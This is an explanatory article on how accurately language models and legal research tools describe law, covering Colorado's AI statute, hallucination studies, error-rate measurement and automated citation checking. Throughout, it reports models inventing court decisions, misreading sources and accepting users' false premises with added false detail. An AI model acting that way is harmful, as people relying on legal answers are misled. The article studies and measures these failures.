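# How accurately language models describe the laws and institutions that govern them

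## What counts as an error when a model describes the law

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find out what the law requires, including the new and unsettled law that regulates AI. Many of the answers are correct, but the false ones tend to read just as smoothly. Researchers use the word *hallucinations* for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Several research groups have measured how often hallucinations appear in legal answers, and their figures range from about one percent to over ninety, partly because the models differ and partly because the groups count different things as hallucinations.

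In December 2026, a software company might ask a chatbot what section 6-1-1702 of Colorado's statutes requires of a company that develops AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and from what date. The state's legislature has changed the answer twice since 2024. The original act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required developers to use reasonable care, from February 1, 2026, to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A year later, *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, *Senate Bill 26-189* repealed and rewrote that part of the code. From January 1, 2027, the same section instead requires a developer to give the companies that use its system documentation of the system's intended uses and known harmful ones, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Only the attorney general can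 enforce this duty, and the act gives private persons no new right to sue.

A model can get the law wrong in three main ways. The first is to cite a source that does not exist. For example, an answer might state the documentation duty correctly but support it with a Colorado appeals court ruling that no court ever issued. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar error from its tests of commercial research tools for lawyers. The AI assistant in Westlaw, a legal database, attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules a paragraph that is not in them.

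A model can also describe a real source wrongly. The compliance website AI Law Tracker made this kind of error, though nothing indicates that a model wrote the entry. In July 2026 the site listed the 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, with the date January 1, 2027, and linked to the bill's official page as the source. The date in the bill's text is February 1, 2026; the 2027 date belongs to the law that replaced it. A reader who only checks whether the source is real will miss the error. For this reason, *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) counts a legal statement as correct only if it is factually true and agrees precisely with the cited source.

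A model can also give a rule that used to be right. "Reasonable care, from February 1, 2026" matches the 2024 text of Colorado's AI law, and a model could support it with an accurate quotation and a genuine link. Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's research tool made this kind of error with abortion law, applying the "undue burden" test that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The EU, like Colorado, has moved dates in its AI Act.

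A complete answer about what the law is today has to account for the statutes, their effective dates and the court order suspending enforcement. The 2024 act had an effective date of June 30, 2026, and the 2026 act, including its repeal of the old text, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, the reasonable-care duty may therefore have been law for the six months between. It had little effect in practice. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 act "never implemented", and the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement of both versions during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI.

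### Where the law comes from

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature, like Colorado's two AI acts. A *regulation* is a more detailed rule that an official or agency makes under a power granted by a statute. For example, the 2026 act requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general's department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that several provisions go beyond the statute. Whether or not they do, a model that reports a draft rule as binding law is wrong, even if it quotes the draft exactly.

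*Case law* is the body of decisions that judges have written. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts generally follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite them often, in a compact format. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the names are the parties, 997 is the volume of a printed series of federal decisions, 762 is the page where the decision starts, 767 is the page that supports the lawyer's point, and the brackets give the court and the year. Each part can be wrong separately. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five types: a case that does not exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. One reference in their experiment, "995 F.2d 348", leads to a real decision, but not the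 grand jury case the model named.

A model also makes a legal error when it misstates an institution's powers, for example by saying that a testing institute can ban a product, even if every name and date is correct. Legislatures write the statutes that govern AI. Regulators, such as Colorado's attorney general, write more detailed rules and pursue violations. Courts interpret the statutes and rules and can suspend them. Standards and testing institutes, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write technical standards and test systems, but generally cannot fine anyone. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models by agreement with the developers and have no legal authority.

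### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A model learns from a very large body of text, its *training corpus*. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well, but it doesn't store the documents for later lookup, so any one statute leaves only a trace in those numbers. When a model answers with no documents and no search, it relies on such traces alone. Magesh and colleagues write of "hazy internal knowledge" and give the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the famous school segregation case. The model gets the year right for a case that famous, but for an obscure one it may give a plausible but false year, partly because training and testing have tended to favor guessing over leaving an answer blank.

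The corpus also stops at some date, the *training cutoff*. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 could have learned only the February 1, 2026 date for Colorado. With a cutoff at the end of 2025, its corpus would also include the June 30 date, alongside a year's worth of older articles that give February. Neither model could have learned about the 2026 act, however good its recall, because the act had not been written yet.

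With *retrieval*, a search component first finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with access to them. Magesh and colleagues compare answering without retrieval to a closed-book exam and answering with it to an open-book exam. The model no longer has to recall the year of an obscure case if the search has found the case, but its answer now depends on which documents the search returns and how the model reads them.

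A search for Colorado's AI law could easily return a page that is wrong. A February 2026 update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Lawmakers Pass Bill on Consumer Protection from AI*, states incorrectly that the act came into force that month after efforts to delay it had failed. The legislature had delayed it in August 2025. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared on June 8, more than three weeks after the governor signed the replacement act on May 14, the date given by Digital Policy Alert. A model that repeats either page will give a wrong answer with a working link. Search tools commonly rank documents by resemblance to the question, as Magesh and colleagues point out, and resemblance is a poor guide to which version of a rule applies in a given place and year. They also warn that a model may repeat what appeared most often in its training text, even when the retrieved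 document differs.

More elaborate systems, called *agents*, plan their own steps and search several times, and they make errors of procedure as well as errors of law. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists misread search results, wrong search terms and premature conclusions alongside invented and misapplied sources. It also reports a "Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason" effect, in which the final answer matches the reference but the reasoning contains errors. A test that grades only the final answer cannot detect these errors.

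A model's error can come partly from the user's question. For example, "What reasonable care must we take under Colorado's AI law?" assumes a rule that has been repealed. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool with a question that falsely assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented when the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct the mistake and added false details. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, describes accepting a user's mistaken premise as probably the most likely bad outcome, and also the most worrying. That is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the example is consistent with it.

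### How an error rate is built

To get an error rate, researchers collect questions, settle on a *reference answer* for each, ask one or more models the questions, and grade the replies by hand or with another model. They then divide the number of errors by a chosen total. Each of these steps can change the result.

Reference answers can be wrong. *Summary of Legislation* (Vivek, 2026), the Colorado legislature's staff guide, states that companies must respond to consumers' requests within 30 calendar days. The enacted text instead gives companies thirty days after an adverse decision to send their explanation, and its section on consumers' requests has no such deadline. A test writer who relied on the guide would mark a correct answer about this deadline wrong.

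The choice of questions matters at least as much. Zhou and colleagues built their 3,414 questions from Chinese legal benchmarks and China's national judicial examination. They tested each closed-ended question four times on each of six screening models and kept it only if every attempt failed. This is a sensible way to study how models fail, but the very high error rates it produces don't predict how often an ordinary user would encounter errors.

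A model's error rate also depends on what the number of errors is divided by. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and declines to answer 15. Model B gets 85 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 5.

| Hypothetical error rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question asked | 25 of 100 = 25% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| Wrong per attempted answer | 25 of 85 = 29% | 10 of 95 = 11% |
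| Wrong among questions not answered correctly | 25 of 40 = 62.5% | 10 of 15 = 67% |

All three figures for Model A are accurate, and any of them could appear in a headline. The rate per question is the chance that a user who asks a question gets a false answer. The rate per attempted answer is the chance that an answer the user has already received is false. The bottom row measures guessing. Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gives the share on which the model gave a false answer instead of declining. Model B does slightly worse on this measure, although it gives false answers to far fewer people. A model that never declined would score 100% on it even if it made only one mistake in the whole test.

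Error rates can also be measured per citation instead of per question. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 prompts for legal documents and checked every case the models cited. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. The share of documents with at least one hallucinated citation can be higher, since a legal document may contain dozens of citations. If each of ten citations in a brief carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one bad citation would be 1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰, or about 49%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower this figure, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, which would raise it. They also call their rate a lower bound because it leaves out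 real cases cited for things they do not hold.

Raw counts of errors mislead when models cite at different rates. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) evaluated older models and found 17 false citations from GPT-4o and 18 from Claude 3 Opus under the same prompting method. Claude had cited more than twice as often, so its error rate was 5.1%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o. Across all the models, 66.9% of references to precedents and 14.8% of references to statutes were false. The pooled rate of roughly 22% is not an accurate measure of either.

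Zhou and colleagues scored the same runs in two ways. When GPT-5.4 ran inside a legal search framework, 90% of runs contained at least one error about the law, but on average only about 28% of the types of legal error that could have occurred in a run did occur. Error counts can also be unclear in court cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, lists ten items of invented case law for *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 New York case, but the description below that count mentions at least six non-existent decisions.

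An error rate of 25% on one test and 6% on another does not show that the second model is four times as reliable. Comparing them would require the same questions, definition of an error, unit of counting, and treatment of declined answers, and models of about the same date with the same access to search. Published tests rarely match on all of these.

### What "trusted" could mean

People who ask whether they can trust a model on the law may mean different things. Some mean whether it is right on average. That is quite useful to someone who asks thousands of questions and can tolerate some mistakes, such as an analyst sorting bills for closer reading. But the software company has only one question, about Colorado, and it can't tell from an average accuracy of 85% whether the answer it got is correct.

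Another meaning is that the model signals doubt when it has reason to. Model A's fifteen refusals are useful in this sense if they fall on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. A model that hedges every answer gives its users nothing to act on. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy, and counts visible signals of uncertainty among the conditions of trustworthiness. It also describes an "accuracy paradox" in which users check less as answers improve, so the remaining errors do more damage. The paper doesn't test this argument with an experiment, but someone who has had twenty good answers in a row could plausibly check the next one less carefully.

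The last meaning is that a reader can check the answer at its source. This works well for Colorado if the answer names the act, the section and the date of the version it describes, because the legislature publishes its acts for free. American case law is harder to check. To verify their models' citations, Liu and colleagues needed both a free archive and Westlaw, which charges for access, and they note that people without lawyers lack access to the commercial databases. A law firm may therefore be able to check a citation that a tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer cannot.

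## Case law: how often models invent court decisions

Invented court decisions made legal hallucinations notorious and were the first kind that researchers measured systematically. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about real decisions of the US federal courts, without giving them documents or search. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with false answers to 58% of the questions, and Llama 2 the least, with 88%. All four models are long out of date, but the results are still cited. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cited the 58% figure shortly before a result for GPT-5.1, a model two years newer, although the two results come from very different experiments.

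### Questions about cases drawn at random

The federal courts have three levels. District courts hold trials, courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court reviews some of the appeals. Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 published decisions from each level, spread across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. Most decisions in such a sample would be unfamiliar to most lawyers.

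There are fourteen kinds of question at three levels of difficulty. The easy questions ask for facts printed at the top of a decision: whether the case exists, which court decided it, who wrote the majority opinion, and its citation. The medium questions ask whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court, and for a word-for-word quotation, an earlier case the opinion cites, and the year the Supreme Court overruled the decision. The hardest questions ask whether two decisions agree, and for a case's facts, its procedural history before and after the decision, its core legal question, and its central holding, meaning the rule it stands for.

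For nine of the fourteen kinds, the researchers could take reference answers from metadata, which are structured records about cases. The Supreme Court Database, for example, lists who wrote each opinion. The researchers put a case's name and citation into a fixed question, took the model's single most probable answer, and compared it with the record.

The other five, such as the central holding, had no such record. For these, the researchers asked the model the same question twice, with some randomness in its answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. Two of the researchers judged 100 of the answer pairs themselves, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the method can't catch an error that the model repeats. GPT-4's measured error rate for the later history of Supreme Court cases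 was only 8%, because it tended to answer both times that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court, when many of those cases went back to a lower court.

The contradiction method missed many false answers. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about central holdings, one per case, by hand in Westlaw. The method had labeled 115 of them free of hallucination, but only 42 of the 300 were accurate, so at least 73 of the 115 were false.

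The 58% to 88% range covers only the nine kinds of question with reference answers, and it averages very different results. GPT-4 never misnamed the court for a Supreme Court case, since the citation identifies the court. It named the wrong court for 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district court cases. All four models were wrong about half the time on whether a court had affirmed or reversed, which is no better than random guessing.

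Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as a non-error, which affects some of the figures a lot. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4 gave a false citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases and only 27% of district court cases, but the district court figure was lower because it declined to answer 73% of those questions. It got about 0.1% of them right, compared with about 14% for the Supreme Court. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 gave false quotations for 23% of Supreme Court cases and declined for the remaining 77%, so it produced practically no correct quotations. With worked examples, it stopped declining and its error rate rose to 100%, even though the researchers accepted approximate matches.

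Across the pooled questions, errors were more common for lower courts and less prominent decisions. For three of the four models, error rates on Supreme Court cases fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth, measured by how central a case is in the citation network. The models did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worse on very old and very recent ones. Regional differences among the appeals courts were smaller, with error rates from about 68% to 76%. The models did comparatively well on the courts covering California and New York but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court, so prominence doesn't fully explain the error rates.

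When the models got a judge's name wrong, they overused a few names. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 to Justice John McLean. Error rates were highest for local district courts, where most people who go to court have their cases heard.

Asking a model the same question again is also a weak check. Dahl and colleagues measured each model's confidence by how often ten further answers matched its first, then compared this with how often the first answer was right. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model, but its consistency was a worse guide to its accuracy than that of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

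### Questions with a false premise

Dahl and colleagues also used real cases to write two sets of questions with false premises. In one set they asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. In the other they asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it has never overruled. Any answer that accepted the premise counted as a hallucination.

PaLM 2 accepted the false premise almost every time. GPT-4 described an imaginary Supreme Court dissent 69% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 34% of the time, but GPT-4 accepted imaginary overrulings less often than GPT-3.5, at 53% against 82%. Llama 2 accepted the premise less than 3% of the time, but many of its answers wrongly stated that the case or the justice did not exist. The researchers had used only real cases and real justices, yet they scored these answers as successful rejections.

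In a separate test, Dahl and colleagues asked models whether real cases existed, with worked examples in the prompt, and Llama 2 said that none of them did. GPT-3.5 tended to do the opposite, confirming the existence of 66% of made-up Supreme Court cases and 97% of made-up district court cases, all with plausible names like "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong". A model can do well by always agreeing if every premise in a test is true, or by always objecting if every premise is false, so a test needs both kinds of question to measure whether the model can tell the difference.

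Dahl and colleagues ask whether a model should be skeptical of its prompt or defer to it. Designers face a trade-off, because a model that defers will repeat the user's mistakes, while one that doubts everything is useless to someone whose question is sound. People without lawyers probably suffer most from models that defer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that they often describe their claims through popular misconceptions because they lack the legal vocabulary, and suggests that this may lead to more hallucinations. That is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

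*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models about artworks and research papers that were either made up or real but obscure. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up. The researchers speculate that a made-up title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one has left just enough for a guess to have some chance of being right. A false legal premise usually mixes real and invented details, such as a dissent that a real justice never wrote in a real case. If the explanation is right, such questions could go on producing errors even after models reliably reject wholly invented cases. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) applies the same idea to legislation, with trap questions in Arabic and English about provisions that don't exist in Saudi data protection law or the EU's equivalent, the GDPR.

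### Cases that models choose themselves

Lawyers and litigants more often ask a model to write something, and the model then picks which cases to cite. Liu and colleagues tested this situation with 92 prompts and eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each model was at some point the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which a person without a lawyer is most likely to use. The researchers collected court filings in which judges or opponents had found AI-invented citations, and reconstructed prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt is a request to write an objection, citing relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving filing fees for a woman who cannot afford them.

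The researchers looked up all of the models' more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were hallucinated. The share fell to as low as 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A difference as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001).

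Although the rate rose, GPT-5.1 still invented citations at roughly a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate, and the experiment did not cover the stronger models available to paying customers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their claim to free and low-cost models, whose rates are "likely not improving", in the plain-language summary of *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The Japanese bar exam study shows a similar pattern on a small scale. Under the same prompting method, 22.8% of the references by o3, the newest of its three models, were false, more than twice GPT-4o's rate. So newer models, at least up to 2025, don't reliably cite better.

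These percentages include only the crudest errors, nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They don't include real cases with made-up quotations or real cases cited for the opposite of what they decided. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) finds a related limit in automatic checks against a database of known citations. Once the database is large enough, a citation that fails the check is very likely fabricated, but the check misses so many errors that its result "cannot be reported as a hallucination rate".

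The work of finding invented citations can also grow when the error rate stays the same. If 5% of citations are invented, a brief with ten citations contains 0.5 invented cases on average, and a brief with thirty contains 1.5. Nothing marks the invented ones, so the opposing lawyer has to look up all thirty cases instead of ten. A lower error rate doesn't reduce the number of look-ups. The lawyer finds about one invented case in every 15 look-ups at a rate of 6.57%, and one in every 81 at 1.23%.

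Newer models cite more cases per document, and Liu and colleagues found that the cases are also less famous. The typical case that GPT-3.5 named had been cited more than 500 times by other decisions, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. A less famous case may suit the argument better, but an experienced lawyer is less likely to recognize it, and it may be missing from the free archives. When the person filing the document doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to, and cheap drafting may also increase the number of documents they receive.

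### Why 58% and 6.57% don't measure the same thing

The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that models became about nine times more reliable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Both teams also tested GPT-3.5. It gave false answers to 69% of Dahl and colleagues' questions, while about 25% of its citations in Liu and colleagues' experiment were hallucinated. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but most of that gap must come from the tests.

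The main difference is whether the researchers or the model chooses the cases. Dahl and colleagues drew cases at random, so the models had to answer questions about decisions that may rarely appear in the training corpus. A model drafting a brief can cite cases that appear there often. It could get a perfect score from Liu and colleagues by citing only *Brown v. Board of Education* and still fail most questions about randomly chosen district court decisions.

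The teams also counted different things. The 58% includes errors such as a wrong judge or a wrong outcome, while the 6.57% reflects only whether a citation leads to the named case. The 58% is a share of questions, with refusals counted as non-errors, whereas the 6.57% is a share of citations, so documents without citations don't affect it. It is unknown how GPT-5.1 would do on Dahl and colleagues' questions, and the 6.57% gives little indication.

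### Newer models

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about the same age as GPT-5.1 or slightly newer. The legal part of their test reuses questions from Magesh and colleagues and adds others modeled on California bar exams. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and another model then asked two follow-up questions. A judging model took up to five claims from each answer, fetched the full text of the sources, and marked a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim.

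Without web search, the rates on legal questions were 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 46.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 46.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 33.5% when it reasoned before answering, and to 25.7% at high reasoning effort. More effort barely changed Opus 4.5's rate. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's rate to 33.0%, but did not lower the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which was 35.6% with search.

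These rates are far above 6.57% because they also count citations to real sources that don't support the claim. Fan and colleagues reported wrong references and unsupported content separately only for questions about research papers. On those questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a wrong reference for 28.1% of claims, and the source did not support 73.8% of claims. With search, the shares fell to 6.4% and 51.6%, so most of the wrong references disappeared but most of the unsupported claims remained. The same probably holds in law, since Fan and colleagues report that unsupported content was the more common failure in every subject where they checked claims one by one.

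The judging model is a weak point. It agreed with two human readers on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, and that check covered ten answers about research papers and none about law. In the legal questions, hallucination rates rose with each turn of the conversation, and the researchers often saw a model repeat a false citation from its own earlier answer.

The evidence is thinner for the models of late 2026. Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of October 13, 2026 put Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. LegalBench tests legal reasoning. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* notes that the benchmark supplies the text to reason about, so a high score doesn't show that a model can name a real case from memory. Results are better for statutes, where the best of 33 models in *NitiBench+* (2026) almost never cited a nonexistent section of Thai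 law from memory. But statutes are easier to cite correctly than precedents, as they were in the Japanese study.

### Using models to check citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could catch the errors that models make. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and altered citations in half of the excerpts so that they would know where the errors were. They then added the 300 answers from Dahl and colleagues that they had checked by hand. The benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have something wrong with them.

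The planted errors follow the five types that the researchers had seen in real court filings. The table gives an example of each type and the share that each of two systems found. One was GPT-5 running as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions, and record which citations it had verified. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar search tools.

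| Type of error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | A person without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada court | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | "830 F.3d at 514" became "830 F.3d at 511" | 53% | 4% |
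| Altered quotation | A filing quoted words from *Chambers v. NASCO* that are not in that opinion | 95% | 72% |
| Real case, unsupported point | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation complaints that the opinion does not discuss | 83% | 66% |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. For every 100 planted errors, it found about 84 but flagged roughly 207 passages, more than half of which were fine. The *F1 score* combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives GPT-5 55.0%. Claude Code flagged about 83 passages per 100 planted errors and found 63 of the errors, for an F1 of 68.8%.

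Claude Code had the higher F1 score, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A lawyer who risks a court sanction may prefer 120 unnecessary look-ups to another 21 missed errors, while a busy clerk who screens every filing might prefer the reverse. In real use, a larger share of the flags would fall on correct citations than in the test, because half of the test's brief excerpts contained planted errors and errors are presumably much rarer in most real briefs.

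Searching helped GPT-5, whose recall was 58.2% without tools, about 26 points lower than with them. Most of the systems found nearly all the invented cases and mismatched names, because a database look-up is enough to check those. Detecting the other three types of error requires the text of the opinion. Errors in page numbers had the lowest recall for five of the six systems, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type to detect. Free archives often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

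Gaps in the free archives also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it took absence from the archive as proof that a citation was fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. In one run, GPT-5 failed to find an unpublished South Carolina decision in CourtListener, searched the web, and accepted the citation after finding a later court opinion that cited the same reference.

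In 36.7% of the invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that GPT-5 missed, the agent used up its 30-step limit before verifying the citation, sometimes after repeating the same fruitless search. Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably get worse with full-length documents, because the excerpts contained a median of two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

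GPT-5 also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs. For instance, the lawyers in *Abbey v. United States* had typed "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". This is a good reason to run such a checker before filing, when a false alarm wastes a few minutes and nobody has yet relied on the citation.

Free access to opinions would make the checking easier for both people and models. Canada has a free national archive, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal has said that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But as of May 2026, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a checker like the one Liu and colleagues built could not run there.

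## Legal research tools that search before they answer

Companies that sell legal databases have much fuller collections than the free archives, and in late 2023 they began connecting language models to them. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, launched Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research a month later. Both tools search the company's database before a model writes the answer, and the companies advertised this as a remedy for hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, claimed that its assistant "does not make up facts". Lawyers who file invented citations often explain that they trusted such assurances, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the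 tools and found false or unsupported statements in the tools' answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions.

### From a question to a cited answer

A user types a question in ordinary English, and the tool turns it into a search. Some search systems match keywords. Others convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. The tool filters the results, passes the best ones to the model with the question, and links the answer to its sources. It may also consult a *citator*, a service that records whether later courts have overruled a case. The vendors publish little about how their tools do this, but the tools list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answers and often infer what had gone wrong.

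The search can return the wrong document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about a fact, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the decision, which is about 900 words long.

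The search can also miss the right document. One question was whether a court should dismiss a wrongful-death suit against an airline after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, retrieved material about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognized that the suit was about negligence and searched for that, but the tool apparently searched without first identifying the legal issue.

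Sometimes the search finds a rule that courts have since abandoned. Westlaw's tool stated an exception to a rule about which claims a court may decide, using a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The answer gave no citation for the exception. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw's citator has flagged. If so, the answer keeps the bad rule but omits the link a reader would need to discover the problem.

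Finally, the model can misread a relevant document that the search found. In a case about the online game Second Life, the court noted that the defendant, the game's owner, had announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property in what they created. Westlaw's tool presented this as the court's own position. Another of its answers described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

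### A real case attached to a false statement

In one answer, Lexis+ AI described Missouri's House Bill 1606 as making unauthorized sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanor. The answer cited *Byrd v. State*, 679 S.W.3d 492.

Lexis+ AI's answer cited a 2023 Missouri Supreme Court decision for a camping ban but left out that the decision struck down the bill containing the ban. Someone who relied on the answer in spring 2024 would have believed the ban was in force. A database look-up would not have caught the error, because the case exists and its name matches the reference. Searching the opinion for "camping" probably wouldn't have caught it either, because the opinion describes the ban in the course of ruling on the bill.

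Magesh and colleagues counted this answer as hallucinated, although LexisNexis could call the citation hallucination-free because the link leads to a real case. They point out that by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be hallucination-free. They also think errors like this one may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

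### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and *preregistered* them, meaning they filed the questions publicly before running the test so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. The set contains 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 questions whose answers depend on the place or date, such as what disability law requires of employers in one federal circuit. Another 30 ask for simple facts about cases, and 22 have a false premise. One of these 22 asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

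The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and into Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4%.

An answer counted as *hallucinated* if it contained any false information, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. It counted as *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant answer, or made correct statements without citing a source for them. The remaining answers counted as accurate, including those that were correct but covered only part of the question. The last column below gives the hallucinated share of all answers except the incomplete ones.

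| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Without search, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it left so many questions unanswered. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

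With 202 questions, chance could move Lexis+ AI's 17% by about 5 points either way and Westlaw's 33% by 6 or 7. The choice of questions affects the rates more. Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and do not present the rates as estimates for everyday use. But the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers normally ask, so the trick questions were not the main source of errors.

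Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. Length explains only part of the gap in error rates. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

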